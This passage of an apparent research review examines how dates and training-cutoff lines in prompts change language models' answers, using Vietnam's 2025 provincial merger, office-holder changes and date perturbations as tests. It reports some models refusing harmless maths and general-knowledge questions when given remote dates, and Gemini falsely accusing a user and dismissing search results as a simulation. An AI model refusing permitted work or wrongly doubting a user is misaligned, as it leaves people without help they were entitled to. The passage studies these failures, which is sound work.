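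Just telling a model to reason is less reliable. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter version of the indirect test, counting only answers that are correct under the pretended cutoff. GPT-4o's score rose from 50.5% to 64.6% when it first restated the cutoff in one short sentence, but fell to 25.1% with the instruction "Let's think step by step". Asai and colleagues suspect that open-ended reasoning leads the model to recall later events and use them. In both studies, models had to ignore facts they learned in training. A model reading recent news has to accept facts it never learned, so it would have no memory of later events to mislead it.

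A date can also change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to time. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) changed only the date in the system prompt and tested nine models on questions whose answers do not depend on it. Accuracy varied by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics, and no date was consistently better. Rewording the system prompt had an effect of similar size. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) found that a median of 6.6% of test items switched between right and wrong when one plausible date replaced another, although the switches largely cancelled out in the total score. So if a model accepts a few more reports after a developer adds the date, some of those changes may be noise. An evaluator can check by repeating the test with several nearby dates that should all lead to the same verdicts.

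## Where the date is placed: tests on Vietnam's 2025 reform

Even with a date in the prompt, a model can still give outdated facts, just as it can still use outdated verb tenses. Phan and Nguyen tested this using a reform of Vietnam's local government that changed the right answer to thousands of questions on a single day. They put the date in different places and checked whether the model answered from the map before or after the reform. Their main results come from models that had already learned about the reform in training, so they are better evidence about whether models default to outdated facts than about whether models accept facts they haven't seen.

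### The reform and the test questions

On 12 June 2025, Vietnam's National Assembly voted to reduce the country's 63 provincial units to 34. VietNamNet's *The historic reshuffle of Vietnam's administrative divisions* counts 28 provinces and six centrally governed cities among them. The merger took effect on 1 July, combining 52 provinces into 23 and leaving the other 11 unchanged. On the same day, Vietnam abolished its 696 districts, the level below the province. According to UNDP's *Local Budget Disclosure in the Context of Administrative Boundary Rearrangement in 2025* (2025), most of their functions went to the provinces and communes. The number of communes and other local units, which Phan and Nguyen call wards, fell from 10,035 to 3,321.

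Vietnam's 2025 reform makes a good test because official tables give the old and new unit for every ward, so nobody has to judge which answer is right. The reform also left many answers unchanged, and these serve as a control.

The main questions give a pre-reform address and ask which province it is in. For 80 of the 120 addresses in the basic set, the answer has changed because the old province merged into one with a different name. For the other 40, the province name is unchanged. A model that treated every province name as changed would do well on the 80 and badly on the 40.

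An answer counts as correct only if it names the new province and not the old one. Phan and Nguyen also counted old-only answers, which name just the old province. These are the most troublesome in practice because the user sees no sign that they are out of date.

### Which models know the reform

Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models. To find out which ones had learned about the reform, they began each question with "after the 2025 reorganization of administrative units". A model passed if it gave the new province for at least half of the changed addresses, and 20 did. The true number may be higher, since three more runs were left out for having too many empty answers, and two of those would have passed. Of the 26 models they ran on their own or rented machines, only Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B passed.

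Naming a reorganization can also encourage guessing. MiniMax-M3's score rose from 0% to 43% with this wording, and Phan and Nguyen think the model may have been guessing a plausible neighbouring province. MiniMax-M3 and two similar models scored between 1% and 8% when the question gave only a date. Guessing may therefore account for part of the score of a model that barely passed.

Many of the 20 models had also learned only the outline of the reform, and supplying a date cannot bring out details that a model never learned. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer could give the new province for 68% to 84% of the changed addresses, but the new ward for at most 4% of renamed wards.

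### One address under each cue

Hòa Hiệp commune was in Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province, which is now part of Ho Chi Minh City. The plain question is "Which province is Hòa Hiệp commune, Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu in?", and the current answer is Ho Chi Minh City.

Fourteen models named only the new province in at most 11% of their answers to such plain questions. These models named only the old province in 14% to 100% of their answers. The rates at the low end of that range are mostly due to answers that named both provinces. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, gave the old province and then mentioned the change in 70% of its answers.

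The plain question contains the old province, so a model could be copying it. Phan and Nguyen therefore also used a version without it, which for this address would be "Which province is Hòa Hiệp commune, Xuyên Mộc district in?" The models did no better, and 19 of the 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. This means they were recalling the old province from training.

The date cue puts a date at the start of the question: "As of October 2026, which province is Hòa Hiệp commune... in?" (October stands in for the recent month used in the tests.) With the date added and the old province back in the question, six models gave only the new province for every changed address. Answers giving only the old province fell to 19% or less for every model except DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (54%) and Haiku 5.5 (62%).

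The reform cue, "After the 2025 reorganization of administrative units, which province...", is the wording used to find out which models knew about the reform. Eight models reached 100% with it. It helped some of the weaker models much more than the date did, raising Haiku 5.5 to 78%, compared with 20% with the date. Unlike the date, though, the cue indicates that something changed, so Phan and Nguyen treat the effect of the date as their main estimate of how much a model knows but does not use by default, and the effect of the cue as an upper limit.

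The tests also checked whether adding any phrase would improve accuracy. On addresses without the old province, a meaningless opening phrase added at most 5 percentage points. The word "currently" worked as well as a date for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. On full addresses, however, the meaningless phrase alone raised the share of answers in which Opus 5.5 put the new province first from 65% to 92%, so some of the apparent effect of a date on that model is unrelated to time.

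A question that mentions Xuyên Mộc district, which no longer exists, might reasonably be about the old map, so the old province may not be a wrong answer. A follow-up test used wards' post-reform names, with no district. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 85% to 93% of answers, which suggests that they had been matching the old form of the address. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform, and Haiku 5.5 for 49%, so the old form of the address does not explain these two models' answers.

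### Moving the date within the prompt

The placement results are post hoc because the criteria that Phan and Nguyen wrote down before scoring their main results do not cover them. Each rate comes from a single run on 80 changed addresses without the old province. With no date, every model in the main comparison gave old-only answers 78% to 100% of the time.

| Where the date appears | Old-only answers, reasoning off | Old-only answers, with reasoning |
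|---|---|---|
| System prompt: "Today is [date]" | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models; 19% for Sonnet 5.5, 31% for Opus 4.7 | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3; 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
| Start of the question: "As of [month and year]" | 10–86% for seven of eight models; 1% for Sonnet 5.5 | None for seven of eight models; 31% for Muse-Glimmer |
| Earlier turn of the conversation, or result of a date tool already in the conversation | 69–99% | Not tested |

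A model that gives outdated answers when the date is in the system prompt may do much better when the date is in the question. For GPT-6 with reasoning off, the old-only rate was 74 points lower with "as of" in the question than with "today is" in the system prompt. The rate was lower with "as of" for all eight models compared, although the 8-point difference for Tencent's HY4 could be due to chance.

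These two versions differ in both wording and position, so the researchers also tested each wording in the other's position. Moving the "today is" sentence into the question reduced old-only answers for six of the eight models. Moving "as of" into the system prompt, as an instruction, helped only three and made GPT-5.6-Terra 12 points worse. Position therefore accounts for much of the difference, and the best wording depends on the model.

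Reasoning matters about as much as position. With reasoning and an "as of" date in the question, seven of the eight models gave no old-only answers. Phan and Nguyen calculate that even with zero out of 80, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, because the addresses come from only 24 old provinces and a model that knows where one province went will usually get all its wards right. Reasoning without a date does not remove the default. On full addresses it lowered Sonnet 5.5's share of correct answers from 51% to 9%, partly because the model started naming both provinces.

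With today's date in the system prompt and reasoning on, Opus 5.5 never named only the old province, but 96% of its answers named the old province first and then the new one. A person reading the whole answer would learn about the merger, but software that takes the first province it finds would store the outdated one.

In a larger test with reasoning off, six models answered 300 addresses from all 29 provinces whose names had disappeared. The "as of" question again gave fewer old-only answers than a date in the system prompt for every model, by 12 to 76 points. Small differences are less reliable, because overall rates varied by up to 10 points when the researchers repeated the basic test three times on four models. Adding a plain system prompt with no date moved some rates by as much as 45 points.

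#### Dates from a tool

A date tool only works if the model calls it when a question depends on the date and then uses the result. With reasoning off and no instruction to call the tool, five of six models never called it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of the questions but gave the old province every time.

The models still mostly gave old-only answers when Phan and Nguyen inserted a tool result with the date into the conversation or stated the date in an earlier turn, so getting the date was evidently not the main difficulty. GPT-6-Luna did better when it had both reasoning and an instruction to call the tool, with 29% old-only answers. Phan and Nguyen tested no other model that way, so the result may not carry over to others.

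A model can accept the date from a clock tool and still fail to apply it to a question about an old address. This failure differs from the one in Karpathy's exchange with Gemini 3, where the model rejected the date until it saw search results.

### Setting the present or scoping the question

Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may establish the current date, while a date in the question may set the period the question is about. Given "Today is 7 October 2026", the model still has to infer that a question about Hòa Hiệp commune refers to the current administrative map. In "As of October 2026, which province is Hòa Hiệp commune in?", the date is part of the question, so Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu is clearly the wrong answer.

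The distinction would explain why reasoning helps, since a model that works through the question has a chance to connect it with the date. It also fits van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that models could repeat a supplied year without changing their verb tenses.

This explanation is incomplete. "Today is [date]" only states the current date, wherever it appears, yet it helped most models more when placed inside the question. Models may give more weight to a date close to the words they are answering. Phan and Nguyen did not look inside the models, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

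The tests also used a date from before the reform, "as of January 2025", for which the correct answer is the old province. Nine of 11 models gave only the old province 88% to 100% of the time, but GPT-6-Luna and HY4 did so only 45% to 46% of the time. For these two, any date may work partly as a hint that something has changed.

When the system prompt gave the date as 1 January 2025, every model gave at least 80% old-only answers. Most models gave the old province even without a date, so the result is informative only for the few that did not. Opus 5.5 had given only 6% old-only answers on full addresses with no date, so it evidently took the date in the system prompt into account.

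### The cost on unchanged addresses

Supplying a date or mentioning the reform made Moonshot's Kimi-K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 less accurate on addresses whose province had not changed. Both models started placing these wards in a neighbouring province. Their accuracy fell by 18 to 21 points when the question included the old province, and by 22 to 28 points when it did not.

Unchanged addresses serve a similar purpose here to fabrications in a test of acceptance. If Phan and Nguyen had tested only changed addresses, the date would have appeared only to help Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3.

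The date and reform cues don't have to lower accuracy on places the reform left unchanged, at least for questions about provinces. They changed the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6, GPT-5.5 and the Claude Sonnet, Opus and Fable models by no more than 3 points on unchanged provinces and addresses. These models could tell which places the reform had affected.

Questions about the ward itself were harder. For wards that had kept their names, a date lowered Sonnet 5.5's accuracy by 22 points and a mention of the reform lowered it by 33. The tradeoff between changed and unchanged cases was clearest in Haiku 5.5. With reasoning on, a date raised its accuracy on changed addresses to 94%, compared with 20% when reasoning was off. But the same combination lowered its accuracy by 18 points on unchanged addresses without the province and by 21 points on wards that had kept their names. A plausible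 explanation is that the model has learned that a large reform took place but not all of its details, so a cue related to the reform leads it to overestimate how much has changed.

Rewriting the question also has drawbacks. Phan and Nguyen told DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the date and had it reword each question before another model answered. This lowered the old-only rate for all six answering models, but it also lowered their accuracy on unchanged places by 8 to 12 points. For 7 of the 80 changed addresses, the rewriting model also inserted the old province as fact.

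For services that handle addresses, the researchers recommend putting the date in the question and also checking places that did not change. Providers may complicate these checks by adding a date themselves. GPT-5.5 gave the current date in all seven probes of the reseller's service, although the researchers had not supplied it, yet it still gave old-only answers to every plain question.

### Office holders with a successor

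Administrative boundaries are an unusual kind of fact, and Vietnam is a single case. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied the same default using 8,746 changes of office between 2010 and 2024, taken from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The changes covered heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They tested four small models without instruction training: two versions of Qwen-2.5, one of Mistral and one of Llama 3.1.

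The researchers did not mainly look at what the models wrote. They compared how probable each model found two names, the older holder and the newer one. Let s(a, x) be the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) of answer a after prompt x. With q as the plain question and q′ as the same question starting "As of [date], who was...", a model has a conflict when:

s(older, q) > s(newer, q), but s(newer, q′) > s(older, q′)

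In a conflict, the model ranks the older holder above the newer one until it is given a date. The researchers also required s(newer, q′) ≥ −3, or at least about a 5% probability per token, to exclude cases where the model had never learned about the newer holder. Depending on the model, 4.1% to 10.3% of the cases that met this requirement were conflicts.

Putting a short date such as "In 2021:" before the plain question made the newer holder more likely than the older one in 61% to 81% of conflicts. Telling the model to answer with the most up-to-date fact did so in only 15% to 42%. These models had no instruction training, which may be why the instruction worked much less well than the date.

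The 61% to 81% is less impressive than it looks because Hossain and colleagues had selected conflicts in which one dated wording already favoured the newer holder, so another was likely to work too. It is more surprising that a slightly different wording failed in 19% to 39% of these conflicts.

Across all 8,746 changes of office, the date had a much smaller effect. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the newer holder in 46.0% of cases without a date and 50.5% with one. Adding the date switched its preference from the older to the newer holder in 7.3% of cases, so it must have caused the opposite switch in about 2.8%. The smallest model's overall gain was half a percentage point.

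The test for whether a model knew the newer holder was also lenient. At 5% per token, a three-token name has a probability of about 1 in 8,000, so a model is very unlikely to write it unprompted. When the models answered freely with a date in front, the newer holder's name appeared in only 1% to 15% of answers. Many answers named nobody, such as one saying that Sri Lanka's head of state is the president. Phan and Nguyen's test was much stricter because their models had to produce the new province themselves.

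The study adds direct evidence that the models contain the newer answer. The researchers copied part of a model's internal state, at a single layer, from the dated question into its processing of the undated one. At each model's best layer, this made the newer answer more likely in 72% to 85% of conflicts.

It also suggests that developers cannot easily add a date only where it is needed. Of the 1,287 cases that were conflicts for at least one model, only six were conflicts for all four. A detector trained to recognise conflicts from a model's internal state did little better than chance, and slightly worse than chance for one model.

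### A date that made answers worse

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of dated questions in *Carpe Diem*. They started with T5-large, a 737-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia as of February 2023. They kept training it on each month's changes, then fine-tuned it to answer questions. Putting "As of May 2023," before every question considerably lowered the accuracy of the models trained up to that month. When asked for a date, these models tended to repeat the one in the prefix.

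This result is weak evidence about current models. Even without the prefix, the models that had to answer from memory got fewer than 6% of the questions exactly right. They had also barely learned the updates, since they picked the outdated answer over its replacement about half the time when given a choice between the two. Kim and colleagues had fine-tuned them on plain factual questions, so they were probably also not used to questions that began with a date. The much larger models in the Vietnamese tests can usually understand the same phrase.

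### Models that had not learned the reform

The models that failed the knowledge test in Phan and Nguyen's study are the closest here to models facing a post-cutoff fact. A date helped most of them little, if at all. The local models other than Muse-Glimmer gave the new province at most 5% of the time under any cue. This is expected, since a date doesn't contain the information that Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu merged into Ho Chi Minh City. Small models without this knowledge answered most questions correctly when given a passage describing the new map.

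More worryingly, mentioning the reform changed accuracy on places the reform left unchanged by at least 10 points in 17 of the 41 models with usable results. This result and MiniMax-M3's guesses both suggest that a model told of an event it doesn't know may accept that the event happened and make up the consequences.

Phan and Nguyen did not ask models in these questions whether the reform was real, and they never tested whether models would also accept an invented reform. For an event after its training cutoff, a model would have only the older answer, and the date alone could at most indicate that the answer may have changed.

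## Cutoff reminders and dates inserted by software

Phan and Nguyen wrote most of the dates in their prompts themselves. In ordinary use, software often inserts the date, and many developers never see it. The same software often adds a reminder of the model's training cutoff. These lines could help a model judge recent claims, but software can also insert the wrong cutoff or a date that is years old.

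### What chat templates and services insert

Zahran and colleagues tested six open models whose chat templates print a cutoff line followed by a date. The cutoff is fixed text in the template, while the date usually comes from the clock of the computer running the model.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Date in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | December 2023 | Today's |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | December 2023 | 26 July 2024, unless other software supplies a date |
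| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 October 2023 | Today's, unless the developer writes a system prompt |
| Granite-3.3-8B (IBM) | April 2024 | Today's, unless the developer writes a system prompt |
| gpt-oss-20B (OpenAI) | June 2024 | Today's |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | June 2025 | Today's, unless the system prompt contains an override command |

A developer who adds instructions to Mistral or Granite removes the date, perhaps without noticing. If nobody sets the date for Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt gives it as July 2024, so a true report from this month, October 2026, appears to come from the future. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models, had a milder version of this problem. Its saved prompts for Llama-3.2-3B contain the date 26 July 2024, although the test took place on 27 September.

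Companies that run models for customers may also add a date to the prompt. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues left the system prompt empty, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could still give the current date. An experiment that compares prompts with and without a date may therefore have a date in both. Published studies rarely contain enough detail to check this. Zahran and colleagues examined 16 accepted papers that used models whose templates insert the current date, and none stated which date the prompts contained.

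### What a reminder should do to true and false claims

A model's failure to recall an event can be evidence that the event did not happen, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the event is dated before the model's training cutoff. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model can recall 95% of major events from before its cutoff. If it cannot recall a supposed major event from that period, Bayes' rule divides the odds that the event happened by 20, because the model fails to recall 5% of real events and all invented ones. It cannot recall any event from after the cutoff, real or invented, so the failure leaves the odds for those events unchanged.

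A correct cutoff reminder lets the model work out whether a reported event happened before or after its training cutoff. The model should then stop treating its lack of memory of an event as evidence against a report from last week, but keep treating it as evidence against a report about 2022. It should accept more genuine claims about events after the cutoff, but also more fabricated ones, because the reminder removes the same objection to both. The reminder alone should therefore not raise d', which measures how well the model distinguishes genuine claims from fabricated ones.

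A developer can also tell the model how to handle such claims. The table shows what each of three instructions should achieve if the model follows it.

| Instruction | Genuine recent claims | Fabricated recent claims |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the supplied date | The model no longer rejects them for being in the future | The model no longer rejects them for being in the future, and accepts the plausible ones |
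| Neither confirm nor deny later events | The model does not reject them, but does not accept them either | The model does not accept them, but does not reject them either |
| Search before judging | The model accepts those that reliable reports support | The model rejects or doubts those without support, but may accept one that websites have repeated |

An instruction to neither confirm nor deny would have prevented Gemini's confident accusations against Karpathy. But it can also stop a model from rejecting a claim it has good reason to reject. For example, a model that knows a politician died in 2020 doesn't need recent knowledge to reject a user's claim that the politician gave a speech last week. The instruction would work better if it applied only to claims that are consistent with what the model already knows.

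An evaluator cannot tell from acceptance rates alone whether a model is following this instruction or calling every claim false, so the evaluator also has to count how often each model denies a true claim.

The instruction to search is the only one of the three that can give the model new evidence about a particular claim. It fails if the model doesn't search, or if the model treats the results as a simulation, as Gemini did in jefftk's examples. A developer may need to combine the search instruction with one to trust the date.

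### A wrong cutoff line in GPT-5.4

In the OpenAI developer forum post *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024, citing its system prompt, and declined to "state reliably" facts from after that month. According to dmarkin, OpenAI adds to every request its own system prompt, separate from the developer's, that contains both a cutoff and the current date.

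Another forum member reproduced the behaviour and noted that OpenAI's documentation gives the cutoff as 31 August 2025. If that is correct, the date in the line was 14 months too early. A third member had obtained news from as late as June 2025 from the model without a web search, so its training data evidently included some events after the date in the line. No one in the thread reported a fix.

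Nobody in the thread posted OpenAI's prompt, and one reply noted that GPT models often misreport their cutoffs. But the template for OpenAI's older gpt-oss-20B contains a line with this same month, so OpenAI may have reused it, though this is a guess.

A reminder that gives too early a cutoff can affect both kinds of error. Suppose a user asks GPT-5.4 about a real event in January 2025. The model may have learned about the event, but the reminder gives it a reason to treat the event as unknowable. If the user instead describes an invented event from that month, the model may decline to judge the claim, or even accept it, despite knowing enough to reject it. The wrong cutoff could therefore make the model worse at telling true claims from false ones about those 14 months. It should make little difference for claims about events after August 2025, because the model has no memory of them.

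*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* provides evidence that models hold back knowledge when a prompt gives an early cutoff. Besides the direct and indirect questions already described, the paper tested 303 words with new or changed meanings. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the ticking of a clock. The prompts moved the models' definitions towards the older meaning about 70% of the time, a lower success rate than on direct questions but far higher than on indirect ones.

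This uneven pattern suggests that a model given a wrong cutoff line could decline to say who won an election and then, in another answer, rely on a policy the winner introduced. The researchers suggest that models fail to hold back later knowledge partly because some training documents are undated, and partly because developers have not trained models on prompts of this kind.

The effect may not be the same size in GPT-5.4, because the researchers tuned their prompts to impose a new cutoff, while the line in GPT-5.4's prompt apparently just stated one. Wording can matter a great deal. Asai and colleagues got better results from two prompts that make a model recall information before it answers, especially on indirect questions. Using one prompt after the other worked best over a wide range of pretended cutoffs.

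The cutoff date stated in a prompt can also be too late. The template for gpt-oss-20B gives June 2024, but when Pęzik and colleagues tested the larger gpt-oss-120B, the quality of its answers had already fallen by September 2023. If the smaller model has a similar gap, it will have little information about early 2024, although its prompt implies otherwise. It could then count that lack of information as evidence against a genuine report from those months. Developers can reduce this risk by stating the date through which the model's knowledge is reliable, if they know it, instead of the date on which its training data end.

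### Tests of reminders

Few experiments have tested reminding a model of its real cutoff. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) built the WikiRecentChanges question set from about 2,400 Wikidata facts that changed in 2025 and 2,381 that did not. In one version of the test, they put a line with the date and the cutoff before the prompt. Phan and Nguyen summarise the result as mostly small gains.

One would expect small gains, since a reminder, like a bare date, does not contain the new answer. The test includes unchanged facts, which can show whether a reminder makes a model doubt answers that are still right, but it includes no fabrications.

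Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested a date hint using evolveQA, a set of 922 questions based on updates from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the World Health Organization. Models often picked the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when answering in their own words. According to Phan and Nguyen, the hint changed accuracy little. But the date in it came before the models' cutoffs, so the result is weak evidence about reminders that time has passed since training.

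#### Muse-Glimmer's template

The largest reported effect comes from Phan and Nguyen's test of Muse-Glimmer-30B, whose chat template includes a block that states the cutoff and today's date. With this block unchanged, the model gave only the new province in 55% of answers about full addresses that had changed. When the researchers removed the block, that share fell to 9%, and 89% of answers gave only the old province. When they put in a date from before the reform, 99% of answers gave only the old province.

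The change with the pre-reform date shows that the model used the date itself, since the presence of a block alone would not explain it. The same block also helped with questions that used wards' new names. For names that also existed before the reform, the model gave the old province 23% of the time with the block and 57% without it.

In the Vietnamese tests, Muse-Glimmer had two advantages over most other models that received the date in the system prompt. It reasoned before every answer, even though the researchers had set its reasoning to the lowest level, and it received the date in its template's own format, which Meta may have used in training. A benefit from training with that format would fit van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that a small model repeats the year in its prompt much more reliably after training with a dated system prompt. Nobody has tested whether either advantage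 explains Muse-Glimmer's results.

Muse-Glimmer had already learned about the reform, so the result still concerns outdated default answers, not facts newer than its training. It also comes from a single model and covers addresses whose province had changed. Muse-Glimmer sometimes overestimates how much changed. Adding a date to the question lowered its accuracy by 20 points on wards that had kept their names.

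### Ordinary dates and questions unrelated to time

Zahran and colleagues tested whether the date in a prompt changes answers to questions where it is irrelevant, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and following instructions. If it does, a change in a model's answers doesn't necessarily show that the model used the date as information. They compared nine dates between 2024 and 2026, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Repeating a test with the same date reproduced every answer exactly, so any difference came from the date.

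Moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of answers between right and wrong, compared with 6.6% across pairs of the nine dates. Changing how many prompts were processed together had about the same effect as the one-day move. One question asked when x² + 1 equals 0 in arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. Llama-3.2-3B missed the solution, x = 1, when the prompt contained the date 10 February 2025, but found it when the date was 12 February.

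Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report larger figures partly because they tested every day of 2024 and compared each model's best and worst days. That gap averaged 2.5 points on multiple choice and 7.75 on mathematics. In Zahran and colleagues' tests, switching between a typical pair of dates changed the total score by about 2 points, and no plausible date they scored produced a statistically significant loss compared with their starting date. But they had only 96 questions per test, so they could have missed small losses.

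The effect also appears in a closed model, GPT-5.1, whose accuracy on one set of difficult science questions varied by up to 4 points over one week in December 2025. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran every test twice each day and got identical scores both times, which suggests that the date caused the variation.

Telling Llama-3.1-8B to reason step by step made its accuracy vary more with the date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the date changed the first few words of the reasoning, which could then lead to a different argument. Models in the Vietnamese tests often used a date better when they reasoned, so reasoning can strengthen both the intended and accidental effects of a date. An evaluator cannot assume that an answer changed for a good reason just because the model reasoned first.

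Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the template during such tests if possible, while Zahran and colleagues recommend using a fixed date and reporting it. Removing the date makes sense for a mathematics test, but removing it from a model in everyday use because of these results would be a mistake, since Muse-Glimmer gave far more outdated answers without its date. A fixed date is better for a test of recent claims, because the date is part of what the evaluator wants to study.

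### Remote dates and Llama's cutoff line

Zahran and colleagues also searched about 3.7 million combinations of day, month and year for the dates that would disturb the models most. The combinations ran from year 0 to 9999 and included dates that do not exist, such as 31 February. Only the two Llama models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. The date 17 January 3846 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on general knowledge by 36.5 points.

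Most of the losses came from refusals. The researchers read 41 answers from Llama-3.2-3B that became wrong when the supplied date was in 1963. The model refused to answer in 25 cases, gave a wrong answer in 10, and broke a formatting rule in 6 by first commenting on the date. One comment was that 1 July 1963 came before the invention of the computer. The model then answered the question, but the commas in its comment broke an instruction to use none.

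Most of the refusals were generic, and only six of the 25 mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff. Llama's template gives the cutoff, "December 2023", directly above the date. A date in 1963 contradicts that cutoff, because a model cannot have learned from text written 60 years in the future. To see whether this contradiction caused the refusals, the researchers changed the cutoff line in Llama-3.2-3B's template and kept the harmful dates.

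| Cutoff line | Accuracy lost on general knowledge, dated 25 February 1941 | Accuracy lost on following instructions, dated 28 September 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (the original) | 18.8 points | 20.8 points |
| Changed to 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Changed to 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| Removed | 7.3 | 3.1 |

Changing the cutoff to 1900 puts both dates after it, and most of the loss disappears, which supports the idea that the model responds to the contradiction. But with a cutoff of 3000, the dates still come before the cutoff, and the loss shrinks by 61% on general knowledge and 40% on following instructions. Some loss also remains when the line is removed, although the date then has no stated cutoff to contradict. Zahran and colleagues conclude that the line's content affects the loss, but that the order of the two dates does not fully explain it. With 96 questions, each point in the table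 is about one answer, so small differences between rows mean little.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B are harder to attribute to the implausible year. The model lost 36.5 points on general knowledge when given the date 17 January 3846, but gained 1 point when given 14 July 3846. One of its refusals did state that its cutoff was December 2023 and the current year was 3846, but that reason applies equally to both dates, so it cannot be the whole cause.

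Llama-3.2-3B was more consistent. On the instruction-following test, with the day fixed at 14 July, it lost 5 to 21 points for years between 1800 and 1990 and recovered by 2000. But its scores also depended on the exact day. On general knowledge, it lost 19.8 points when the date was 1 July 1963 and only 5.2 when it was 14 July.

The other four models also had cutoff lines, and some received dates from long before their cutoffs, but refusals did not lower their scores on these tests. On a separate set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, some remote dates doubled Mistral's refusal rate from 12% to 24%. Plausible dates did not significantly change how often any model refused such requests.

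### Doubting an impossible date and doubting a correct one

A model has good reason to doubt a date that does not exist, falls before its cutoff, or is so far in the future that nobody would still be running the model. Llama's objection to 1963 was therefore reasonable, even though it wrongly said 1963 was not a valid date. Refusing a mathematics problem because of the date was unreasonable, since the answer would be the same in any year.

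Gemini's doubts were a different error, because a model in normal use should expect a date a year or two after its cutoff. Zahran and colleagues gave the Llama models a starting date of 14 July 2026, two and a half years after the models' stated cutoff. With this date, the researchers' check for refusals flagged none of Llama-3.1-8B's answers on general knowledge or school mathematics. But the model had no reason to discuss recent events in those answers, so the result doesn't show that it would accept a news report from 2026.

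A model can also fail to detect an impossible date. Granite scored 5.2 points higher than usual on the general knowledge test when given the date 30 February 1577, although the difference was not statistically significant. Ignoring the date did no harm on that test, but it would in a question about how many days have passed since an event.

Stale dates cause more trouble than impossible ones because they look plausible. If software tells Llama-3.1-8B in October 2026 that the date is 26 July 2024, nothing in the template contradicts this, because the date is seven months after the stated cutoff. If the user then pastes in a genuine report from 2026, it will conflict with the system prompt, and an instruction to trust the supplied date would lead the model to reject the report.

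An evaluator could test whether a model's doubts are justified by giving it the correct date, a stale one, one from before its training cutoff and one centuries ahead, each with the same set of genuine and invented reports. The model should accept the correct date. It should question the pre-cutoff and far-future dates but still do unrelated work. It should question the stale date only when it sees good evidence that the date is old, such as search results from several independent newspapers.

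## Retrieved passages and search results that carry dates

Search software usually gives a model each page's text and date. If the model accepts a new fact, either the text or the date could be the cause. An experimenter can separate the two effects by adding, removing or changing the date while keeping the text the same. Phan and Nguyen did this in a part of their Vietnamese tests not yet described here, and Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) did it with web pages in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. Other studies in this area mostly give models newer text and don't vary the dates.

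### Two passages about one commune

Phan and Nguyen gave retrieved passages to seven small models that had not learned about Vietnam's 2025 reform. Without passages, the models correctly answered at most 1% of questions about changed wards in merged provinces. With a passage describing the new map, they correctly answered 71–98% of a mixed set of 1,262 questions.

The researchers then gave the models an old and a new passage together. When Vietnamese Wikipedia had an article, they used one version from before the reform and one from after it. Most wards have no article, so they used a program to generate short passages from the official tables and dated them 1 June or 1 October 2025. The old passages were therefore outdated but had once been true.

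One question asks which commune now covers the area of Lạc An commune, in Bắc Tân Uyên district, Bình Dương. The current answer is Thường Tân, and the outdated one is Lạc An. A pair of passages for this question might look like this (the wording is invented):

- 1 June 2025: Lạc An is a commune in Bắc Tân Uyên district, Bình Dương province.
- 1 October 2025: Thường Tân is a commune in Ho Chi Minh City. It was formed under the 2025 resolution from communes including Lạc An.

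The first passage repeats the names in the question and offers an easy answer. The second explains what happened to Lạc An, so a careful reader could answer correctly without seeing either date. The dates add only that the second passage is four months newer.

When the small models had both an old and a new passage from the same kind of source, 14–30% of their answers were outdated, compared with 2–19% when they had only the new passage. Putting the date above each passage recovered at most 4 points.

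The dates may have helped so little because the text already made the order clear, as in the example. Models this small may also use dates poorly. A harder test would use two passages whose text differs only in the province named, with no mention of a merger, so that only the dates would show which passage is newer.

The style of the passages seems to have mattered more. On the 220 questions where the new passage came from Wikipedia and the old one from the program, the small models' rate of outdated answers rose to 32–62%. The program's passages give the answer in a plain sentence, while the answer can be hard to find in an encyclopedia excerpt. But these questions were harder anyway, since some models gave outdated answers to as many as 34% of them even when given only the new passage.

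Five models that had learned about the reform gave outdated answers to only 0–5% of questions when both passages came from the same kind of source. These models were also larger or came from other companies, so their knowledge of the reform may not explain the low rates. Phan and Nguyen warn that all these results are probably better than they would be with real documents, because the program wrote the new passage for 79% of the questions in their full set.

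### Choosing between versions by date

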